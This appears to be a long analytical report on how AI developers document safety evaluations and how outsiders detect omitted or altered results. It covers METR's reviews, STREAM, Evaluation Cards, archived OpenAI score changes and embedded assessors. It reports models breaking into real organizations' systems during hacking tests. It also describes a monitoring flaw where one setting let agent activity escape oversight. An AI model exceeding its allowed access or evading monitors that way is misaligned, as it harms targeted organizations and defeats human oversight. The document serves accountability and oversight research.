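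METR was harsher about the February report's section on automated research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had again surveyed its staff, and METR thought the answers were weak evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poor at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still concluded that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

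By October, examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions before publication.

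The public and private versions differed most clearly in the section on automated research. Anthropic's early warning threshold was twice the pace of AI progress before AI began to speed it up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible it had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

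METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models might already have crossed the threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic had a commercial reason to withhold the underlying figures, but it could have published the caveat, which would have told competitors little about how to work faster. Leaving it out made the company's public verdict sound firmer than its private one. According to the private report, though, the central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

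METR's own estimate had a similar problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the estimate harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies speed up.

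### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had already raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, a month before the September card. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it did so for the same reason, recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It's encouraging that Anthropic changed the rating in response to evidence, but it isn't clear what "low" means or how anyone could show that it was wrong.

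Years without a catastrophe can't settle whether the risk is "very low" or "low". Anthropic gave no figures for these ratings, but as an invented example, if "very low" meant a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per year and "low" meant 0.1%, a year without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely under either rating. It would take about 3,300 such years to multiply the odds of "very low" against "low" by 20.

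Outsiders can at least check whether the risk rating follows from the report's argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's main claims led to a rating of "very low", which the company then raised to "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but points out that one of the claims already required it. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as goals planted in a model through its training data, as "low", so if that risk is part of the total, the total can't be "very low".

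Readers can also check the facts behind a rating, if the company searches thoroughly enough to find them. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. They then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

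The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about it when it rated that model's sabotage risk "very low" in February. METR agreed in March, partly because no major incidents had been discovered in public use. METR might have agreed even if it had known about the break-in, which happened during a test. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence if nobody has searched the transcripts. In its 2025 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents to support this kind of argument.

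The rating would be more useful if it came with a rough range of probabilities and the kinds of incident that would raise or lower it. Anthropic would still have to estimate the probabilities by judgement, but readers could see whether a new incident should have changed the rating.

### The case for overall judgement

Developers can reasonably object to letting a fixed score decide whether a model is dangerous. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended changes to the company's safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He was answering Nathan Calvin, who had complained that the policy no longer committed Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk.

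Test scores go out of date quickly. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to treat any model that beat virologists on a multiple-choice test as a weapons risk, GPT-4o would have triggered the rule, probably as a false alarm. Companies that expect false alarms may set their cut-offs too high, or choose tests that their models are sure to fail. Judging the evidence as a whole also lets a company act on a danger that its tests missed.

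Applying a numerical threshold, such as Anthropic's factor of two, also takes judgement. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores found that progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, but Brinsa notes that other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also relied on overall judgement when it accepted the February conclusion about automated research, based on evidence that wasn't in Anthropic's report.

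Judgement is easiest to sway when a model is ready to launch. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, and that they would act if a model seemed obviously risky but hadn't technically crossed one. Mowshowitz would let companies loosen their rules on good evidence, but wants the bar for doing so to be much higher than it is now, especially when a pending event prompts the change.

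Developers can base a verdict on overall judgement and still state in advance what would invalidate it. These conditions need not be test scores. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic listed the claims that had to remain true for its assessment to cover later models. METR suggested adding the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because a rival might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, which would give the model more chances for sabotage. Anthropic could check that claim against its customer list.

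## Reporting checklists and how published reports score on them

Developers rarely write down what evidence would overturn their conclusions, and until 2025 no widely used standard called for this. STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, covers this and 27 other items. Other researchers have since built tools that check published results on a much larger scale. These projects are good at finding missing details about a published test, but much worse at detecting when a report omits a test entirely.

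### The STREAM criteria

McCaslin and colleagues expanded an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The resulting checklist has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Whether a score is strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability |
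| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered, and who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | Whether the tested version was the one released |
| Model performance | 3 | Results under other conditions, or a statement that nobody tested them |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and how long they had |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before launch |

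Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further details needed for full credit. A report earns one point for meeting the full criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing if it misses any part of the minimum, even if it includes some of the further details.

Suppose the invented company writes that its model averaged 52% on the virus test over five runs, compared with 55% for virologists. It gets half a point for giving the average without explaining why that is the right statistic. It gets nothing for uncertainty because it left out the margin of error, which is the minimum requirement, and gave only the number of runs, which counts as further detail. Adding the 95% confidence interval would earn it the full point. The company also gets nothing for describing the human sample until it says how many virologists took the test.

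Some criteria are alternatives, since a developer normally describes either human graders or an automated grader, and either reports human scores or explains why it has none. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to a typical test, and only 19 or 20 to a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader.

The information has to be in the report itself. If the paper that introduced a test gives human scores, the developer gets no credit for them unless it repeats them there. Google could lose points under this rule for splitting its Gemini 3 Pro material among several documents. But a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if an attestation covers them.

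Several STREAM criteria reduce how much readers have to infer from what a report omits. For example, a developer that didn't test its model with different tools or safeguards must say so, so readers know it isn't withholding a bad result from such a test. It must also state whether notable disagreements arose over the results, even if the answer is no. Another criterion requires the developer to state whether a low score is strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. This would have helped readers of the Claude 4 card, in which Anthropic used LAB-Bench scores without repeating its earlier warning about the test. Anthropic would have had to either repeat the warning or contradict it.

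The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It isn't sufficient for red teaming or for uplift studies, in which people attempt difficult tasks with and without AI help. McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to hacking and AI research, and planned to update it. There doesn't appear to be a second version yet, and no developer seems to have publicly committed to following the first.

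According to McCaslin and colleagues, the "Audit Cards" that Staufer and others proposed in 2025 would record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the testers' computing resources, their access to data and any independent review. *EvalCards* proposes a shorter summary with a section for safety results and a clear procedure for disputing the developer's claims.

EvalCards applied its form to three models. For OLMo 2, an open model, the only safety score it found was an average over six datasets, which could hide a bad result on any of them. It found no safety tests for Qwen3-4B-Base. Google's announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned an internal safety review but gave no findings. A short form makes such gaps obvious because the safety section is blank.

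### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues published a comparison of the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports with the STREAM reporting standard. All three reports predate the standard, so the companies couldn't have written them to satisfy it. They were also among the most detailed of the time, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower.

For most tests, two of the three researchers separately checked every criterion, noted the relevant passages and gave reasons for their scores. Only one did the first check of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree, and invited each company's safety team to object. They found that scoring still required some subjective judgement. All three had helped write STREAM, so the comparison doesn't show whether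 outsiders would apply it the same way.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, highest count for any test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, highest count for any test | 5 of 19 |
| Best practice from all three reports combined | 16 of 23 |

The last row shows the best results because it describes a hypothetical report that combines the best parts of the real ones. At least one report fully satisfied eight of those 16 criteria, but no report met the minimum for seven of the others.

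Reed and colleagues call the differences between companies "low hanging fruit", since each company could copy what its competitors already do. That reasoning applies less easily to the seven criteria that nobody met, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating specifically what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

A sample question should be the easiest of these items to provide. Anthropic had a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether the questions required models to recall facts or plan a procedure. Publishing one question with the dangerous details blacked out would have made this clear, with little risk of contaminating training data.

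Developers have better reasons to withhold some details of elicitation, because these might help attackers or competitors. An attestation could cover those details. Companies that rely on overall judgement may also find it hard to say in advance what would change their minds. Reed and colleagues suggest that these companies publish a set of results that would indicate a higher risk, which they could later revise. OpenAI has since done a little of this by publishing warning levels for individual tests.

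The Gemini report shows how much it can matter to leave out one item, in this case human experts' scores. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, so readers could see only that the new model did somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, so none of the six clearly showed it to be below expert level.

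The revised chart exaggerates the model's lead on the virology test, because the experts answered a harder format than the model did. Still, Google's readers needed the human scores to judge whether the results were reassuring, and Google could have added most of them in a few lines.

### Evaluation Cards and its 102,000 results

Three people needed several rounds of work to score three reports. *Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, automates a simpler kind of check. Its website combines published test results with descriptions of the tests and flags missing information. That month it covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from leaderboards, common testing software and direct contributions, so a private test of a model's dangers would appear only if somebody submitted its results.

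The project found that 48,698 of 50,461 entries (96.5%) lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Each entry is a combination of a model, a test and a metric. An entry fails if its record omits the temperature or the maximum output length. Entries for AI agents must also include a plan and limits for the run.

These settings can affect scores, since a tight limit may cut a model off before it finishes reasoning. But an entry can fail because one number is missing, even if the tester described everything else, and an entry can pass without naming the harness. All of the agent entries failed automatically because none had a plan or limits on record. Developers may also have published some of the missing settings somewhere the software didn't look. According to *How the four signals are computed*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, the website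 now checks eight items, including the harness and the number of attempts, and skips those that don't apply to a particular test.

A score can be correct even when the report omits a setting. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the team behind the underlying results database reran tests from HELM, a public leaderboard, and got results that mostly agreed well with the official ones. The team traced the exceptions to faults in procedure.

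Developers documented their tests less completely than outsiders did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both groups had reported results, outsiders' records included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers' records included none.

The project also found that 98.2% of 49,865 such pairs had results from only one party. That party is often an outsider, so the figure is not the share of developers' claims that go unchecked. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 95.5% of the models had results only from outsiders. OpenAI had supplied 13% of the results for GPT-5. Results that came only from developers were most common for agent tests, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

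The 98.2% may also be somewhat too high. The software has to identify when two records refer to the same benchmark, and it was right for only 77.4% of a sample of 200. If it counts one benchmark as two, it misses that two parties reported that benchmark.

When different organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5, for example, scored 84.7% on a set of mathematics problems according to one website and 98.9% according to another. Cases with two reports are rare and may not be typical, and mismatched names could account for some of the gaps. Still, these disagreements are a good reason not to rely on a single report.

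The project also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its 28 documentation fields filled in. This probably reflects the project's own coverage more than how well benchmark makers document their tests, because the project had automatically generated descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the tests that GPT-5 had taken, those with a generated description scored 93% for completeness and the others scored 11%.

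Silence about a safety benchmark is weak information unless readers had reason to expect a result, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The EvalEval Coalition calls such silence "itself information" in *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, but it is more careful in its advice on citing the data, where it warns against treating a blank as a failure.

### Transparency and safety rankings

Rankings of whole companies get more public attention than checklists but are less informative about evaluation reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant decline from the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, and the same article reports that neither shared any information about its models' risks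 or what it did to reduce them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on a four-point scale like the one American universities use. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

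Neither overall score is a good measure of how well a company reports its evaluations. The transparency index also gives points for disclosing training data and environmental impact, so a company can improve its score without publishing another safety result. The safety index also covers governance and safety commitments, so a company could publish excellent evaluation reports and still lose marks for weakening a commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

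The rankings also go out of date quickly. The transparency index assessed xAI on Grok 3, and the safety index appeared about a week before xAI published its detailed Grok 4.5 card. A STREAM score for a particular model's report would be far more useful than either ranking to a customer who wants to know how thoroughly the developer tested that model.

### Complete paperwork about weak tests

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if its tests or conclusions are highly flawed. They argue that a complete report at least gives outside experts the information they need to find the flaws. For example, Meta's published account of its hacking test let security researchers at Google work out why the scores were so low.

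McCaslin and colleagues also tried to make it hard to earn points with empty text. A developer could answer a vague question, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed, with almost anything, so McCaslin and colleagues ask about details like the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

*Evaluation Cards* acknowledges a risk of safetywashing if companies present high completeness scores as proof of good testing. To discourage this, the project states that completeness measures only documentation, and it gives no letter grades or pass marks. It concedes that these steps can't fully prevent the misreading. The website still shows percentages, and a company could quote "93% complete" in its marketing as easily as a letter grade.

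These replies are convincing when an expert reads the report, but weaker when a busy customer or official looks only at the total. A company that wants a good total has an incentive to favor multiple-choice tests, which are easy to document and exempt from STREAM's six criteria on graders, even though open-ended tests often measure danger better. Google could have greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's STREAM score by documenting its six multiple-choice tests better, while still withholding its experts' red-teaming results.

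The best remedy is for a competent reviewer to judge the tests as well as the documentation, as METR did when it called Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence. A checklist can speed up such a review because the reviewer has to ask for fewer missing details.

A checklist score also doesn't depend on where in a report the information appears. Under a rule like STREAM's, the web browsing results that Anthropic left out of its Mythos 5 summary would earn the same credit in the body of the card as in the summary.

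Omitted tests are a bigger problem. STREAM's scorers grade each test that appears in a report, so a test the developer leaves out can't lower the result. If the invented company had documented its virus test badly, it could improve its scorecard by deleting the test. Readers would need evidence from outside the report to know that the test existed.

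## How outsiders detect omitted or altered results

Evidence of a deleted test or an altered score can come from an older card, an archived web page or the account of someone who saw the original result. Anyone can check some of these sources online, but others require money, a contract or a job at the developer.

### Comparing releases, cards and promises

The simplest check is to list a developer's releases and look for a report on each one. This can show that no report was public on a given day, which is how the Midas Project could complain about Grok 4.5 in the six days before its card came out. It can't detect what a published report leaves out. A search can also find no report for innocent reasons, such as the developer having covered the model in a report on a whole family.

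Outsiders who rely on an existing list of system cards can mistake a gap in the list for a missing card. Free Systems' index has only one xAI entry, for Grok 4.6, but xAI also published cards for Grok 4.20 and 4.5.

A reader can compare two cards from the same developer by listing every test in the older one and looking for each in the newer one. AI Lab Watch used this method to show that the Claude 4 card had dropped an earlier warning about LAB-Bench. The comparison proves that the developer changed what it reports, but not that it did so because of the result. A test may disappear because models have saturated it or because the developer reorganized the document. The method can't detect tests that neither card mentions.

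A safety framework should give outsiders a firmer standard, because a developer that doesn't report a promised test has either skipped it or withheld the result. But the promises are often worded loosely enough to allow either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible". A card that reports no outside tests would be consistent with any of these promises. Cotra similarly complains that what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is mostly too general for anyone to verify or disprove.

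### Archived pages and the GPT-6 Astra launch

Internet archives save dated copies of web pages. If two copies of a page contain different scores, the publisher must have changed the page in between. The copies don't show why, and they don't capture any change that the publisher makes and reverses between them.

Forlini used archived copies to reconstruct what happened to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time and then withdrew it. Five snapshots from 2:23 to 3:11 showed a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2% for Astra. OpenAI announced the post on X at 3:32, but the link returned an error. A sixth snapshot, from about 5:20, had new figures for five tests, and OpenAI had changed some of them again by the next evening.

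| Figure | First version | Later version | By the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI considering a return to 5.5% |
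| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | No further change reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported |

Halving the hallucination rate made Astra look much more reliable, but Sol's rate fell too, and the gap between the two models narrowed slightly, from 8.0 points to 7.4. The mathematics changes helped Astra more. Its FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to 14.6.

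Four of the eight changes made Astra look better relative to the other models, and four made it look worse. This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI made corrections regardless of who benefited, although the largest change, the drop in Fable 5.1's mathematics score, favored OpenAI.

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so the figures would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. It first attributed the post's withdrawal to a bug in its publishing system, then to an internet outage, and finally to a reason it couldn't disclose but said was unrelated to the scores.

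Random variation could easily explain the 0.2-point change in coding, but it is a poor explanation for a 9.8-point drop or for three figures that changed and then returned exactly to their original values. A fresh run would be unlikely to reproduce all three, so OpenAI was probably switching between existing sets of results. This could still have been an innocent mistake. Different teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which might have used the wrong set in a hurry.

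The system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which makes its figures harder to judge. With 200 questions, 4.2% is about eight errors and 2% is four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 questions, the same rates are 84 errors and 40, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy criticized this omission. They also said that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that doing so is "better for their marketing".

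Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. Chen said the checkpoint, time limits, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch, so late updates to scores weren't surprising. But Chen wanted companies to report what changed in the test when they revise a score. OpenAI already does some of this in the change log at the top of Astra's system card. A similar note on the launch post would have answered most of the questions that the snapshots raised.

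The archive also can't show changes made before a company first published a page. Forlini knew about one such change only because OpenAI had sent journalists an embargoed draft. The draft listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but Forlini later found 99.99% in the live post. OpenAI said that it always verifies scores before publication and that such adjustments are normal.

### What an automated tracker finds

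Software can compare saved copies of web pages every day, but most pages change constantly for reasons unrelated to safety. On September 4, 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' published documents, flagged a revision to OpenAI's page for the GPT-5.5 system card. Its summary wrongly reported that OpenAI had removed a link to its account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The page text that ConductAtlas printed below the summary still includes the link. OpenAI had only added its new Astra overview to the "Keep reading" list, which pushed out an older post about data retention.

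The next day ConductAtlas flagged the GPT-5 card's page because of the same list, and this time it correctly noted in its summary that the safety text hadn't changed. Both changes were trivial, and ConductAtlas rated both "low severity". Two alerts are too few to show how often trivial changes trigger alerts. But if the service numbers its saved versions in order, it saved about 130 in three days across all the pages it follows, and somebody has to read the alerts to find any that matter.

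The tracker also missed the most important document, the GPT-5.5 system card. It compared only the ten or so sentences on the page that introduces the card and links to it, so OpenAI could have changed a score in the card without triggering an alert. A more useful tracker would save the full card and flag only changes to numbers, test names and conclusions, though a person would still need to work out whether a changed number was a correction.

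### Rerunning public tests

Anyone who pays for access to a model can run a public test on it, as Mahajan and a co-author did by accident with GPT-5.2 Pro. A high score shows that the model can do the task. If the developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities suggested otherwise, those tests understated the model's ability, whatever the reason.

An outside test that scores lower than the developer reported is much weaker evidence of altered results. ARC Prize's standard harness gave Astra 62.7% on a test where another harness gave it 99.9%, and neither result was dishonest. OpenAI acknowledges that it gets its scores under the best possible conditions and that the models in ChatGPT may perform slightly differently. The version customers use also usually has safeguards, so it may refuse questions that the model answered for its developer.

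Chance alone can produce a large gap between a company's reported score and an outsider's. The invented company's five runs of its virus test averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If it published the questions and an outsider ran them once under identical conditions, a score anywhere from about 42% to 62% would not be a good reason to doubt the company.

Outsiders can't rerun a private test or obtain a version of the model without safeguards. Even when they can run a test, their result doesn't prove that the developer saw the same result and withheld it, because the developer may never have run that test.

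### Outside testers' own reports

Developers often give outside testers early access to a model and then summarize the testers' findings in the system card. If the testers publish their own account, readers can compare the two. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, keeps a list of its work for system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it lists tests of strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, along with comparisons to other recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. If OpenAI's card had left out the sabotage tests, a reader could prove it from this list, although OpenAI might have omitted them only to keep the section short.

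Testers' reports can also reveal weaknesses in the testing. In 2025 METR disclosed that it had relatively little time to test o3 and expected more effort to raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A developer's one-paragraph summary could easily omit that warning.

If an external tester publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether the tester found nothing interesting, was too busy to write a report, or failed to get approval to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers, which required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contracts also treated their own terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it named several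 that it had approved.

Testers can make a redacted report more informative by describing what they removed. Sato, who worked on METR's GPT-5 report, listed three kinds of redaction: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato stated that none of them affected METR's conclusions. However, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to the checklist increased METR's confidence that the test results weren't misleading. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement of those answers without seeing all the details.

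Early access usually covers only the last version or two before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Disclosures by staff

Employees may know about tests and versions that outsiders have never heard of. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's benchmark scores by using an internal version instead of the one it released. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Outsiders whose own scores didn't match the published ones could have suspected this, but they couldn't have ruled out an innocent difference in settings.

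The word "fudged" doesn't specify which scores Meta changed or by how much. Someone who saw only part of the work could mistake a properly discarded faulty run for a suppressed bad result, and former employees may have grievances. A disclosure is much stronger if it comes with a document or a dated result that others can check.

Staff sometimes reveal an important detail while defending their company, as Roon did by mentioning the earlier checkpoint of o1. Such disclosures are too haphazard to rely on, and silence from staff is poor evidence that a report is complete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that employees may withhold information even when official reviewers question them, because of psychological, organizational or legal pressures.

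### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works for an independent organization but has access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in the developer's offices. In the first such exercise, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes one flaw METR found, in which changing a single setting relabeled an agent's activity so that it avoided the monitoring entirely. Nobody could have found this flaw by reading a system card or using a paid account.

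Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto over what the six evaluators publish. But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

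METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how these terms work in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

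Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR had the right to disclose that it had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a large improvement on a system card, where readers may not know that anything is missing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who might have interpreted it differently couldn't examine it.

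OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

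Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Readers could use a refusal to decide where to direct their questions, although OpenAI might have a good security reason for it.

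OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't see the most worrying result if it came from one of those models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. That is a useful safeguard if the committee acts on it, but outsiders couldn't check.

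Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency" rights, which let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined. An employee's remark about an unreported test might therefore reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

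Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Colleagues' casual messages are a likely place to find a test that no official document mentions. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but considers the program well short of what Altman promised.

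Developers can also influence when findings come out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but a long one could mean that customers learn about a model's problem only after its replacement has gone on sale.

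*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that if developers arrange reviews case by case, they may be more willing to invite assessors when they expect favorable findings. It also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. The paper recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would give developers less control over when they are assessed.

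Readers also need to know which redactions a statement covers. The statement in METR's Frontier Risk Report covers only redactions that were important to its conclusions. METR explains that companies removed other supporting details without any note in the text. Companies could also have left the project silently before approving the use of their private information. The statement is good evidence of METR's confidence in its conclusions, but it doesn't show what the companies withheld.

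### A test that nobody mentions

An assessor looking for unreported tests could ask the developer for a complete list and compare it with records that are harder to alter, such as logs of computing time. This would work only if the assessor had access to those records and the agreement with the developer covered the subject of the unreported tests. Transluce, for example, is reviewing alignment tests, so it would have no particular reason to come across a test about viruses.

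Suppose the invented company runs its virus test for the first time, gets 71%, and doesn't report the result. No earlier card included the test, and the company promises only to "assess biological risks" in its framework, so readers of the new card can't see that anything is missing. An outsider with a different virology test might discover that the model is good at virology, but not that the company already knew. Outsiders will learn that the company ran the test only if an employee discloses it or an assessor finds the result and can publish it.

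## What the law requires an evaluation report to contain

If the invented company is large enough for the new AI laws to cover it, whether it can lawfully withhold the 71% depends on the kind of duty those laws impose. If they only require it to publish something, a page with the model's release date and languages is enough. If they also list subjects the report must cover, the company must address each one, though perhaps in only a sentence. If they require truthful reporting, the company must not mislead readers but may still be allowed to leave the result out. It would clearly have to disclose the 71% only if the laws required it to report every test.

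California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require a report, name some of its contents and ban misleading statements. None of these laws requires a developer to report every test. The European Union's rules come closer to doing so, but the full report goes to a regulator instead of the public. As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules are in force.

### California's SB 53

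California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

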